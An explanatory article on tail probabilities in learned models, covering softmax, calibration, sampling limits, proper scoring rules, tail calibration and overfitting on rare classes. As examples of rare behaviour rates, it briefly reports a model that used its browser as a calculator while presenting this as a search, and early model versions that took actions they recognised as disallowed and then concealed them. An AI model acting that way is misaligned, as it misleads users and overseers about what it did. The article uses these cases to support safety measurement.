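# Can Learned Models Assign Meaningful Probabilities to Extremely Rare Events?

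## What does it mean for a model to call an event one in a million?

A probabilistic model takes a description of a situation and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each thing that might happen. Banks use such models to predict defaults, weather services use them to forecast rain, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots on them. Many of the probabilities are moderate, like a 30% chance of rain, but the same models also produce very small ones, often in large numbers. Some of these are for the outcomes people most want to avoid, such as a record flood, a failed brake, or a chatbot giving instructions for making a poison. Statisticians call the probability of an event far out in a distribution a tail probability, which in practice usually means odds below about one in a thousand.

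Any computer can output 0.000001, so how meaningful the number is depends on how the model arrived at it and on exactly what it is the probability of.

### From raw scores to probabilities

Many of these models are neural networks, functions with a great many adjustable numbers that developers tune on examples. The last layer of a network that sorts inputs into classes produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

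$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 6.9 gives the lower-scoring class a probability of about one in a thousand, 13.8 gives one in a million, and 20.7 gives one in a billion, so adding 2.3 to the gap makes that class about ten times less likely. Mathematically, softmax never returns exactly zero, so the network gives a positive probability to every class on its list, including classes with almost no examples in the training data.

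Developers usually train these networks with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a million, the loss is 13.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that only the true conditional probabilities minimise this loss on average. For example, if an event happens with frequency $q$ and the forecast is always $p$, the average loss is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = q$. Training therefore pushes softmax outputs towards real frequencies, which is the main reason to expect them to mean anything. But the result describes the ideal minimum, and how close a real network gets with a handful of rare examples is an empirical question.

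### Three quantities with one name

People use "probability" for at least three different things a model can supply, and much confusion about tiny probabilities comes from switching between these meanings.

An *event forecast* is a number for how likely something is to happen in the outside world, and its accuracy depends on what happens there. If an engineer asks a chatbot how likely a certain bridge is to fail next year and the chatbot writes "0.1%", that number is an event forecast. Other examples are the output of a classifier that flags bad loans and the share of simulation runs that produce rain when a weather service repeats its simulation from many slightly different starting points (an "ensemble").

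A *text probability* is the probability of a string of words. A language model is a network whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and softmax gives a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence, each given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole sentence. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of two phrases that sound alike, "to recognize speech" and "to wreck a nice beach". A speech recogniser can choose the first because a language model gives the second a much lower probability.

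Language models assign tiny probabilities even to ordinary text. *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes a contest for compact language models in which the baseline entry needs 1.2244 bits per byte of text. Each bit halves the probability, so at that average rate a hundred-character sentence has a probability of roughly one in 7 × 10³⁶, and a text reaches one in a million after about sixteen characters, or three words. Better models give higher probabilities, but they are still tiny. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) lists compression rates between about 3% and 13% for a range of larger models, and at 8% a hundred-character sentence has a probability near one in 2 × 10¹⁹. A text probability of one in a million therefore doesn't mean that the text describes anything unusual. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which tests whether language models separate improbable events from impossible ones, has to average the log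 probability over tokens because a continuation that splits into more tokens tends to score lower whatever it describes.

A *behaviour rate* is how often the model itself does something. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the cleanest definition. For a given model, distribution of inputs and yes-or-no property of the output, it is the probability that a random input leads to an output with that property. This is a definite number even if nobody has measured it. For example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in each, and predicted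 from the results that calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. In GPT-5.4's actual traffic, their automated graders found it in 35.2 of every 100,000. The 35.2 is a measurement of a behaviour rate, while the 1.7 is an event forecast about a model.

The rate depends on both the model and its inputs, so the same model would have a different rate with different users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider a single query and define its elicitation probability as how often repeated sampling from it produces a given behaviour. Developers often report only an upper limit. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal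 them. That means fewer than ten cases per million interactions, and possibly far fewer.

Text probability equals behaviour rate in one case, when the behaviour is writing an exact reply to a fixed query and the system samples its tokens directly from the softmax probabilities. Jones and colleagues use this to calculate, in a single pass and without sampling, how likely a model is to produce a particular harmful sentence.

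We cannot infer an event's probability directly from the probability a language model assigns to text about it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a sentence about the toss will reflect how people write about coins, and language models lean towards "heads" anyway. A model rewarded for predicting the toss correctly should answer "heads" every time, so its probability of writing "heads" should approach 100%. Only a model that has to report the chance of heads should output 60%. The same gap between text and reality appears with bananas, which language models lean towards describing as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

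Wagner and Abend conclude that to get the probability of an event, one should have the model write it out, and that much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error. They concede that the written numbers are often badly calibrated too, but their argument is about which number refers to the event, not how accurate that number is. For tail probabilities, the argument seems hard to reject. If a model asked to predict a coin toss gives the word "tails" a probability of one in a million, that doesn't show that the coin rarely lands tails.

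### Calibration and base rates

The usual standard for an event forecast is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. The same standard applies to rare events, so if a model gives each of 100,000 events a probability of 0.1%, about 100 of them should happen.

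Published calibration scores seldom test probabilities as low as one in a million. The most common score covers only the class that the network ranks top, and a rare outcome is almost never that class. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) argue for scoring the probability of every class, but the vast majority of softmax outputs are so small that they can dominate the score. They suggest, as one remedy, leaving out every probability below a cut-off such as 0.01 or 0.001. This is sensible for comparing image classifiers, but it excludes all predictions of very rare events. A good top-class score, or a good score with such a cut-off, is therefore no evidence about probabilities of one in a million.

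A forecaster can also be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. If a company has 100,000 machines and 100 will fail this year, a forecaster who gives every machine the base rate of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a mechanic decide which machines to inspect. Suppose a second forecaster gives 10,000 of the machines a 0.91% chance of failure and the other 90,000 a 0.01% chance, and 91 machines fail in the smaller group and 9 in the larger. This forecaster is also calibrated, and a mechanic who inspects only the smaller group will find 91 of the 100 failures.

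Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference by defining calibration over a set of cases, where the probabilities should add up to the number of events. Calibrated probabilities therefore tell us how many events to expect, but not which cases they will be. The second forecaster's extra quality is called sharpness or refinement, and Höltgen notes that it trades off against calibration because finer predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

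### Events that happen once

Checking calibration requires a group of comparable cases, which many events that people worry about lack. A given bridge, for example, either fails next year or stands. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with two imagined worlds. In one, the chance of rain is one half every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No record of wet and dry days could distinguish the two worlds, so outcomes alone cannot establish the "true" probability of rain on a particular day.

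Forecasters can estimate the probability of a single event from how often such events happen in a group, but they have to choose the group. To estimate the chance that a woman named Alice dies within a year, an insurer could look at women of her age with her blood pressure, or could also match her weight, job and marital status. Each choice will generally give a different answer, and a group that matches everything known about Alice is too small to estimate a frequency from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) applies it to the view that a calibrated risk score is the right degree of belief about an individual, and finds that proponents of this view give no argument for moving from a group's frequency to an individual's probability.

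Höltgen is less troubled. On this view, a probability is the output of a method, which includes a choice of what to look at, rather than a property of the event. It is therefore sensible to pick a method that can be expected to be calibrated on the cases one cares about. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, the figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen accepts it as her own risk, provided one adds that it depends on the model, as every probability does. Even roulette odds depend on the model. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the wheel better than the standard odds did, and used it in casinos.

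This seems the more workable position, but it makes trust in a one-off forecast depend entirely on the method's record elsewhere. Höltgen admits that someone who makes only a few grave decisions cannot count on calibration across so few cases. A good record still gives some reason to trust the next forecast, but for a one-in-a-million forecast that record would have to include very many similar ones.

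Roth and colleagues still offer a way to contest such numbers. If two models disagree substantially on many cases, an analyst can find a large group of cases on which their average predictions also clearly differ, and measure what happened there. At least one model must be wrong about that group. The analyst corrects it and repeats the process, and the models soon agree on almost all cases, though they may both still be wrong. The method is less useful for tail events because it measures disagreement by the difference between the two probabilities. In their example, two forecasts agree if they are within one percentage point of each other, so forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million for the same disaster count as agreeing.

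### Errors as ratios

Subtracting one small probability from another can hide a large error. The difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the first is a thousand times the second. Over a million cases, the first implies about a thousand disasters and the second about one. Researchers who work on small probabilities therefore measure errors as ratios. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. The squared difference is almost zero, so they score estimates by a formula that depends only on the true value divided by the estimate. Jones and colleagues compare base-10 logarithms and count how often a forecast is within a factor of ten of the true value.

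Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller. By this measure, their calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, although it missed by only about 0.03 percentage points. If a forecast is exactly zero and the event happens even once, the ratio is infinite. To avoid this, they add half an event to every count, so zero cases in 100,000 becomes roughly one in 200,000.

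With errors that large, calling a probability "meaningful" can mean that it passes any of several tests. The weakest test of the number itself is whether it has the right order of magnitude, which the calculator-hacking forecast failed. Another test is whether more dangerous cases get higher probabilities. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The forecaster who gave every machine 0.1% was within a factor of about ten for both groups of machines but didn't rank one above the other, while a model whose probabilities are all a thousand times too small may still rank every case correctly.

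The remaining test is whether the probability is accurate enough to choose an action by, which depends on the losses involved. In an example of Höltgen's, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 3. The expected loss is then $1-p$ for carrying it and $3p$ for leaving it at home, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds 25%. If getting wet is instead a loss of 999,999, the threshold drops to one in a million. This calculation ignores the chance that the model behind the probability is wrong, but it shows that the accuracy a decision needs depends on where the threshold lies. With a threshold of one in a million, a forecast of one in a thousand still leads to the right precaution when the truth is one in ten thousand, an error of a factor of ten. A forecast of one in two million leads to the wrong choice when the truth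 is one in 500,000, an error of only a factor of four.

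## How can a very small probability be checked?

The most direct way to check a probability is to count. Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. On average it happens $np$ times, and for small $p$ the count typically strays from that average by about $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error of the estimate is therefore $r \approx \sqrt{np}/np = 1/\sqrt{np}$, and solving for $n$ gives

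$$n \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

Estimating a probability of one in a million by random sampling, with a relative error of 10%, takes 10⁸ trials, in which the event happens about 100 times. For one in a billion, it takes 10¹¹. Wu and Hilton ran small language models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often particular tokens were the top prediction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in such a run, which leaves a relative error of about 48%.

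### When nothing has happened yet

Often the event doesn't occur during testing. Counting then gives an estimate of zero, which, as Wu and Hilton note, cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. But it does give an upper limit. If the event has probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is larger than $(\ln 20)/n \approx 3/n$. So $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on $p$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a million trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below three in a million.

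*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require observing about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate.

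Suppose a company's cars have driven 270 million miles, almost the shorter distance of 275 million. That is plenty for comparing injuries, since human driving would have led to about 200 reported injuries over the same distance. It is borderline at best for deaths, because the 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. The longer distance, 8.8 billion miles, is more than thirty times what the cars have driven.

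Rejecting a wrong probability takes fewer trials than measuring the correct one. Suppose one model puts the chance of a failure at one in a million and another puts it at one in a billion. Three million trials will produce at least one failure with 95% probability if the first model is right, and almost certainly none if the second is right. The number of trials needed to choose between two very different probabilities is therefore about three divided by the larger one.

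Event forecasts usually vary from case to case, but the same arithmetic applies to their sum. If a model's forecasts for many independent cases add up to 100, the number of events should be within about 10 of that most of the time. Independence matters because a flood that destroys a thousand houses is closer to one event than to a thousand, so an insurer with a million policies in one valley has far fewer than a million independent trials.

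### Why ordinary scores miss errors in the tail

Researchers seldom have 100 million cases, and they usually judge a model by a score averaged over a test set. The most popular measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

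$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{frequency}(b) - \text{average forecast}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Researchers usually group forecasts into ten to twenty bins of equal width. With ten bins, forecasts of 1% and 0.001% both fall in the bin from 0 to 10%, although the first is a thousand times the second. Nixon and colleagues warn that overestimates and underestimates in the same bin can cancel out. For example, a model might give 1% to a million cases whose true rate is 0.001%, and 0.001% to another million whose true rate is 1%. The average forecast and the observed frequency are both about 0.5%, so the calibration error is close to zero even though every forecast is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

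This cancellation happens in practice. On a standard set of small images, Nixon and colleagues found that one correction method appeared to cut the calibration error from 0.024 to 0.007. When they scored each class separately, the error fell only from 0.030 to 0.021. They recommend bins that each hold the same number of predictions, which would put more bins where most forecasts fall. This helps, but the score still measures the difference between the predicted and observed probabilities, which hides large errors in their ratio. A bin of forecasts near one in a million would also need about 100 million forecasts for its observed frequency to be reasonably reliable.

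Proper scoring rules avoid the bins. These are scores under which a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. Log loss is one, and another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the error raises the expected log loss by

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

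and the expected Brier score by $(p-q)^2$. Take a true probability of 10⁻⁶ and a forecast of 10⁻⁹. The log loss rises by about 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the Brier score by about 10⁻¹². For comparison, forecasting 51% for a fair coin raises the log loss by 2 × 10⁻⁴, over thirty times as much. Training a network on log loss therefore puts very little pressure on it to get the tail right. Correcting a one-point error on coin tosses improves the average far more than correcting a thousandfold error on an equal number of potential disasters.

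The penalty also depends on the direction of the error. If the forecast in this example is a thousand times too high instead of too low, the log loss rises by about 10⁻³, which is 168 times as much. So, for errors of the same ratio, log loss penalizes forecasts that are too low much less, even though underestimating the probability of a disaster is usually the dangerous error. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites a proof that underestimates and overestimates incur unequal penalties across a broad family of proper scores. Every strictly proper score has the same optimum with unlimited data, but in the paper's experiments on real datasets, the choice of training score changed the performance of networks pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data.

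Test sets add noise to these small differences, because the result depends mostly on whether the rare event happens to occur in the sample. If the event has a true probability of 10⁻⁶ in each case, there is a 90% chance that it never happens in a test set of 100,000 cases. The forecast of 10⁻⁹ then gets a slightly better log loss than the correct one. If the event does happen, the forecast of 10⁻⁹ has a log loss 6.9 nats higher on that case and scores much worse overall.

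### The forecaster's dilemma

A very small probability should not be checked only against the cases where something extreme happened, although the press does this after financial crashes and courts sometimes do too. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

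*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a statistical problem. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. The paper demonstrates this with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster doesn't know it and always reports the long-run average of zero.

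Over 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster was off by 0.64 on average, the ignorant one by 0.80 and the extremist by 2.51. But the extremist did best on the outcomes above 1.64, which are the highest 5%. Its average error on those was 1.16, against 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 2.04 for the ignorant one.

This happens because extreme outcomes are mostly the result of extreme noise, which nobody could have predicted. If the predictable part accounts for a third of the variance, the perfect forecast averages only 1 when the outcome is 3. The extremist's forecast averages 3.5 in those cases, so it looks more accurate. The perfect forecast looks even worse when the predictable part accounts for less of the variance.

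*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting cases by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. A forecaster who knows that only extreme days will count can exaggerate without penalty, because nobody checks the forecasts for quiet days. The paper describes the same incentive in a shop, where managers ask whether the forecast was any good when the strawberries run out by midday.

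Giving disasters extra weight, instead of dropping the other cases, causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a developer counts every disaster $w$ times in the log loss. The expected loss is then $-wp\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand and $w = 1000$, the best forecast is about 50%. A model trained this way may still rank cases well, but anyone who reads its outputs as probabilities will overestimate the risk by a factor of 500.

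Lerch and colleagues note that the bias disappears if the evaluator groups cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. For example, an evaluator can collect every case to which a model gave a probability above 1% and count how many turned into disasters. Because the group includes the false alarms, the count reveals exaggerated forecasts.

### Scoring the tail without rewarding exaggeration

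For numerical outcomes such as rainfall or losses, a forecast is a whole distribution. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold $z$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $y$ is the observed outcome, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at or below the threshold $z$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the integrand by a weight $w(z)$. To focus on the tail, one can set the weight to 1 above some level, say 100 millimetres of rain, and to 0 below it.

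The weight applies to thresholds rather than to outcomes, so the score stays proper. Every day is scored, including dry ones. On a dry day, a 30% probability of heavy rain adds 0.09 to the penalty for each millimetre of threshold given that probability, while a 1% probability adds 0.0001. A forecaster who predicts a flood every day will therefore get a poor score over many days.

The threshold-weighted CRPS removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it barely penalizes small absolute errors in probability. At a threshold that the rain exceeds one time in a million, a forecast of one in a billion adds only about 10⁻¹² to the expected score per millimetre. The score also excludes everything below the chosen level, so two forecasts can get the same score even if they give completely different probabilities for ordinary rain.

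### What no scoring rule can guarantee

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can guarantee that a forecast with a nearly optimal expected score has the right kind of tail. Take any true distribution $G$, and suppose that the forecasts under consideration include one with a heavier tail than $G$ and all mixtures of the two. Then for any margin, however small, some forecast has an expected score within that margin of the best possible, even though the ratio between its tail probability and the true one grows without limit further out.

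The proof builds such a forecast by mixing the true distribution, with weight $1-\lambda$, and the heavy-tailed distribution $F$, with a tiny weight $\lambda$. The propriety of the scoring rule alone implies that the expected score gets worse by at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times a fixed number, so a small enough $\lambda$ makes the loss negligible. But far enough into the tail, $F$ dominates the mixture, however small $\lambda$ is.

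For example, suppose the true chance of exceeding a level $t$ is $e^{-t}$, and the chance under the heavy-tailed distribution is $1/(1+t)^2$. Mixing the heavy-tailed distribution into the true one with a weight of one in a million raises the expected CRPS by less than 10⁻¹³, which no realistic test could detect. Yet the chance of exceeding 50 rises from about 2 × 10⁻²² to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of some two trillion.

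Brehmer and Strokorb also show that the difficulty remains if forecasters report only a single number that describes the tail. One such number is the shape parameter of extreme value theory, which measures how fast a tail thins out, and another is the largest value the outcome can take. In a mixture of two distributions, the heavier tail alone determines these numbers, even if its weight is minute, so no scoring function can make the true value the unique best answer. Under mild conditions, this remains true even if forecasters also report any finite list of quantities that can be scored. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends the result about whole distributions by showing that it also holds when several scoring rules are used at once.

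This limitation is less serious than it sounds for most practical purposes. A strictly proper score still gives the true distribution the best expected score, although the margin may be too small to notice. The theorem concerns behaviour infinitely far into the tail, and many decisions need only a probability at a definite level, such as the height of a particular dam. Brehmer and Strokorb say that high quantiles can still be scored. To score a forecast of the level that the outcome exceeds one time in a thousand, one can apply a penalty of 0.999 for each unit by which the outcome is above the forecast and 0.001 for each unit by which it is below. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the cases beyond such a quantile, can be scored together with the quantile. These scores still need enough observations near the level in question, so they have the same data problem as counting.

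### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly, instead of hoping that an average score will reveal a problem. They separate two ways in which a forecast of extremes can go wrong, because the chance of exceeding a high level is a product:

$$P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t)\cdot P(Y > t + x \mid Y > t)$$

One factor is the *occurrence* of an exceedance, or how often the outcome passes a high threshold $t$. The other is its *severity*, or how far past $t$ the outcome goes.

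To check occurrence, an analyst divides the number of outcomes above $t$ by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding $t$. If those probabilities add up to 200 and the outcome exceeds $t$ 300 times, the ratio is 1.5 and the model underestimates the frequency of extremes. To check severity, the analyst takes each outcome $y_i$ that exceeded $t$ and finds where it fell within the forecast for exceedances:

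$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)}$$

A $z_i$ of 0.5 means the outcome fell at the median the forecast implied for cases beyond the threshold. If the severity forecasts are right, the $z_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

One ratio combines both checks. For each $u$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\hat R_t(u) = \frac{\text{number of cases with } y_i > t \text{ and } z_i \le u}{\sum_i \bigl(1 - F_i(t)\bigr)}$$

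A forecast is tail calibrated if this ratio, computed with unlimited data, approaches $u$ as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. The diagnostic plot draws the ratio against $u$ for several thresholds, and a good forecast gives curves near the diagonal. At $u = 1$ the curve shows the occurrence ratio, so a curve that ends at 1.5 means that extremes occurred 1.5 times as often as forecast. A curve that ends at 1 but sags below the diagonal means that the extremes that occurred were larger than forecast, so the forecast's tail is too light.

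Neither check is enough alone. A model whose tail probabilities are all ten times too small can still describe severity perfectly, because the factor of ten cancels out of $z_i$. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster with the opposite failure, who issues the right variety of forecasts but on the wrong days. This forecaster's average probability of an extreme is correct at every threshold. But extremes mostly occur on days when conditions favour them, and on those days the forecaster has usually predicted something much milder and so fails the severity check completely.

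A forecast can pass both checks and still be uninformative. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is tail calibrated, just as a forecaster who gives every machine the base rate is calibrated. The authors propose splitting the cases into groups by information available in advance, such as the season, and drawing the plot for each group. In a simulation with a million cases, three groups were enough to show that the long-run forecast was miscalibrated within groups, while a forecast that used the information passed in all three.

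### A test on European rainfall

Allen and colleagues tried the method on one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. The raw forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its simulation 51 times for each day. If none of the 51 runs exceeds some high level, the raw forecast gives a probability of zero for exceeding it. The researchers therefore also tested a smoothed version, and two versions that corrected the average and spread of the runs using twenty years of past forecasts.

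Both corrected versions were trained by minimising the CRPS and differed only in the shape of the distribution. One used a logistic distribution, which is a common choice for rainfall and has a fairly light tail. The other used a generalised extreme value distribution, which comes from the theory of maxima and can have a much heavier tail. The logistic version's average CRPS was only about 1% better.

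In the tail plots, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres because their tails were too light, while the extreme value forecasts stayed close to the diagonal. Someone choosing by CRPS alone would have picked the logistic version, despite its worse tail. This is probably the most practical reason to check tail calibration separately, since the problem arose with ordinary data and two standard distributions, not with a forecast designed to get a misleadingly good score.

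The winner, the extreme value version, had mixed results in the formal tests. At 10 and 15 millimetres, every other method failed both the occurrence and the severity test by a wide margin. The extreme value version passed the severity test at 15 millimetres, with a p-value of 0.83, but failed it at 5 and 10. It narrowly failed the occurrence test at 15 millimetres, with a p-value of 0.04 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. The tests assume that all the pairs are independent. This is doubtful for neighbouring stations under the same storm, so the p-values are probably too small.

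More importantly, 15 millimetres is only about the 99.5th percentile. About 400 of the 81,548 observations would lie above it, which is enough for a useful plot, but a one-in-a-million level would probably leave none. Tail calibration is defined using a threshold that rises without limit, but the analyst has to stop raising it where the data run out. The plot can't test an extrapolation beyond that point, though it can support one.

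### When the true probability is known

Researchers who develop estimation methods can sometimes find the true probability by brute force, as Wu and Hilton did with their billions of samples. They can then score a cheap estimate against the truth instead of against a single outcome of 0 or 1. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$D(p, q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

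The penalty is zero when $q = p$, and a tenfold error receives the same penalty at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. Underestimates are penalized much more than overestimates. An estimate a thousand times too low has $p/q = 1000$ and a penalty of about 992, while one a thousand times too high has $p/q = 0.001$ and a penalty of about 5.9. Log loss penalizes the overestimate more, by the same factor of 168.

The squared difference between the logarithms is a simpler choice and treats overestimates and underestimates equally. Wu and Hilton also report it, but note that it isn't proper. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely values for the true probability, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. The squared log error is lowest on average for an estimate of 10⁻⁶, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. But the overall probability of the event is the ordinary average, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so that estimate is fifty times too low.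 The Itakura–Saito loss is lowest on average when the estimate equals the ordinary average.

Its main weakness is that an estimate of exactly zero costs infinitely much, and sampling methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton got around this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those true values in real use, so the adjustment gives the methods help that they wouldn't otherwise get. They propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss instead:

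$$B(p, q) = p^{\alpha - 2}\int_p^q \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The integral adds up the distance from the true probability between $p$ and $q$, with more weight where probabilities are small. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much more weight, and therefore how much more the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability.

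Several familiar losses are special cases when $\varepsilon$ is zero. The loss with $\alpha = 2$ is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss, and $\alpha = 0$ gives squared error, apart from a scale factor. For small probabilities, $\alpha = 1$ gives the expected excess log loss divided by $p$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the formula becomes $2\sqrt{p/q} + 2\sqrt{q/p} - 4$, which is symmetric in $p$ and $q$.

The table compares the losses for a true probability of one in a million. The last row uses $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, the value Parulekar and Liu chose for $\alpha = 1.5$.

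| Loss | Estimate 10⁻⁹ (1000 times too low) | Estimate 10⁻³ (1000 times too high) | Estimate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, expected increase | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| Log loss, expected increase | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 992 | 5.9 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 59 | 59 | 1,065 |

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the consequences of the errors. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons between methods, about 2 for product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where false alarms matter less than missed dangers. At $\alpha = 3$, with $\varepsilon$ at zero, the penalty for a thousandfold underestimate is a million times the penalty for a thousandfold overestimate, so an estimator could score well by guessing high. In their tests, the ranking of the two best methods changed with $\alpha$, so it is best to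 choose the value before looking at the results.

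## What do neural networks learn about outcomes they rarely see?

A bank that trains a neural network on a million loans, of which 100 defaulted, can estimate the overall default rate with a relative error of about 10%. But if the defaults are spread evenly across 50 kinds of borrower, each kind has only two, and the relative error in its default rate is about 70%. To estimate an individual loan's probability of default more precisely, the network has to rely on patterns it learned from the rest of the data, which may not hold for the rare cases.

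### Overfitting falls hardest on the rare class

Networks also tend to fit their few rare examples too closely. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why with a simplified version of a network's last layer. Each example is a list of numbers, called features, drawn from its class's bell-shaped cloud, and the two classes' clouds overlap. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and predicts the rare class if the total is positive.

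If there are enough features per example, such a classifier can separate its training examples perfectly even though the clouds overlap, because it can fit the random variation in each example. Log loss then has no minimum, because doubling all the scores always lowers it. Further training therefore pushes the probabilities for the training examples towards 0 and 1, whatever the true frequencies are.

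One of their simulations had 10,000 examples with 4,000 features each, and 15% of the examples belonged to the rare class. The scores of new examples followed a bell curve for each class. The scores of the training examples followed the same curves, except that every example that would have landed on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, was at exactly the minimum distance on the right side. More than half of the rare-class training examples were in this position. The classifier can move training scores only by a limited total amount, and moving a small class uses little of that total, so the rare class is distorted the most. The scores of new examples are not moved, and the classifier misclassifies the rare ones most often. The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained the last layer of existing image and text networks on unbalanced data, including a set of film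 reviews in which the rare class made up 2%.

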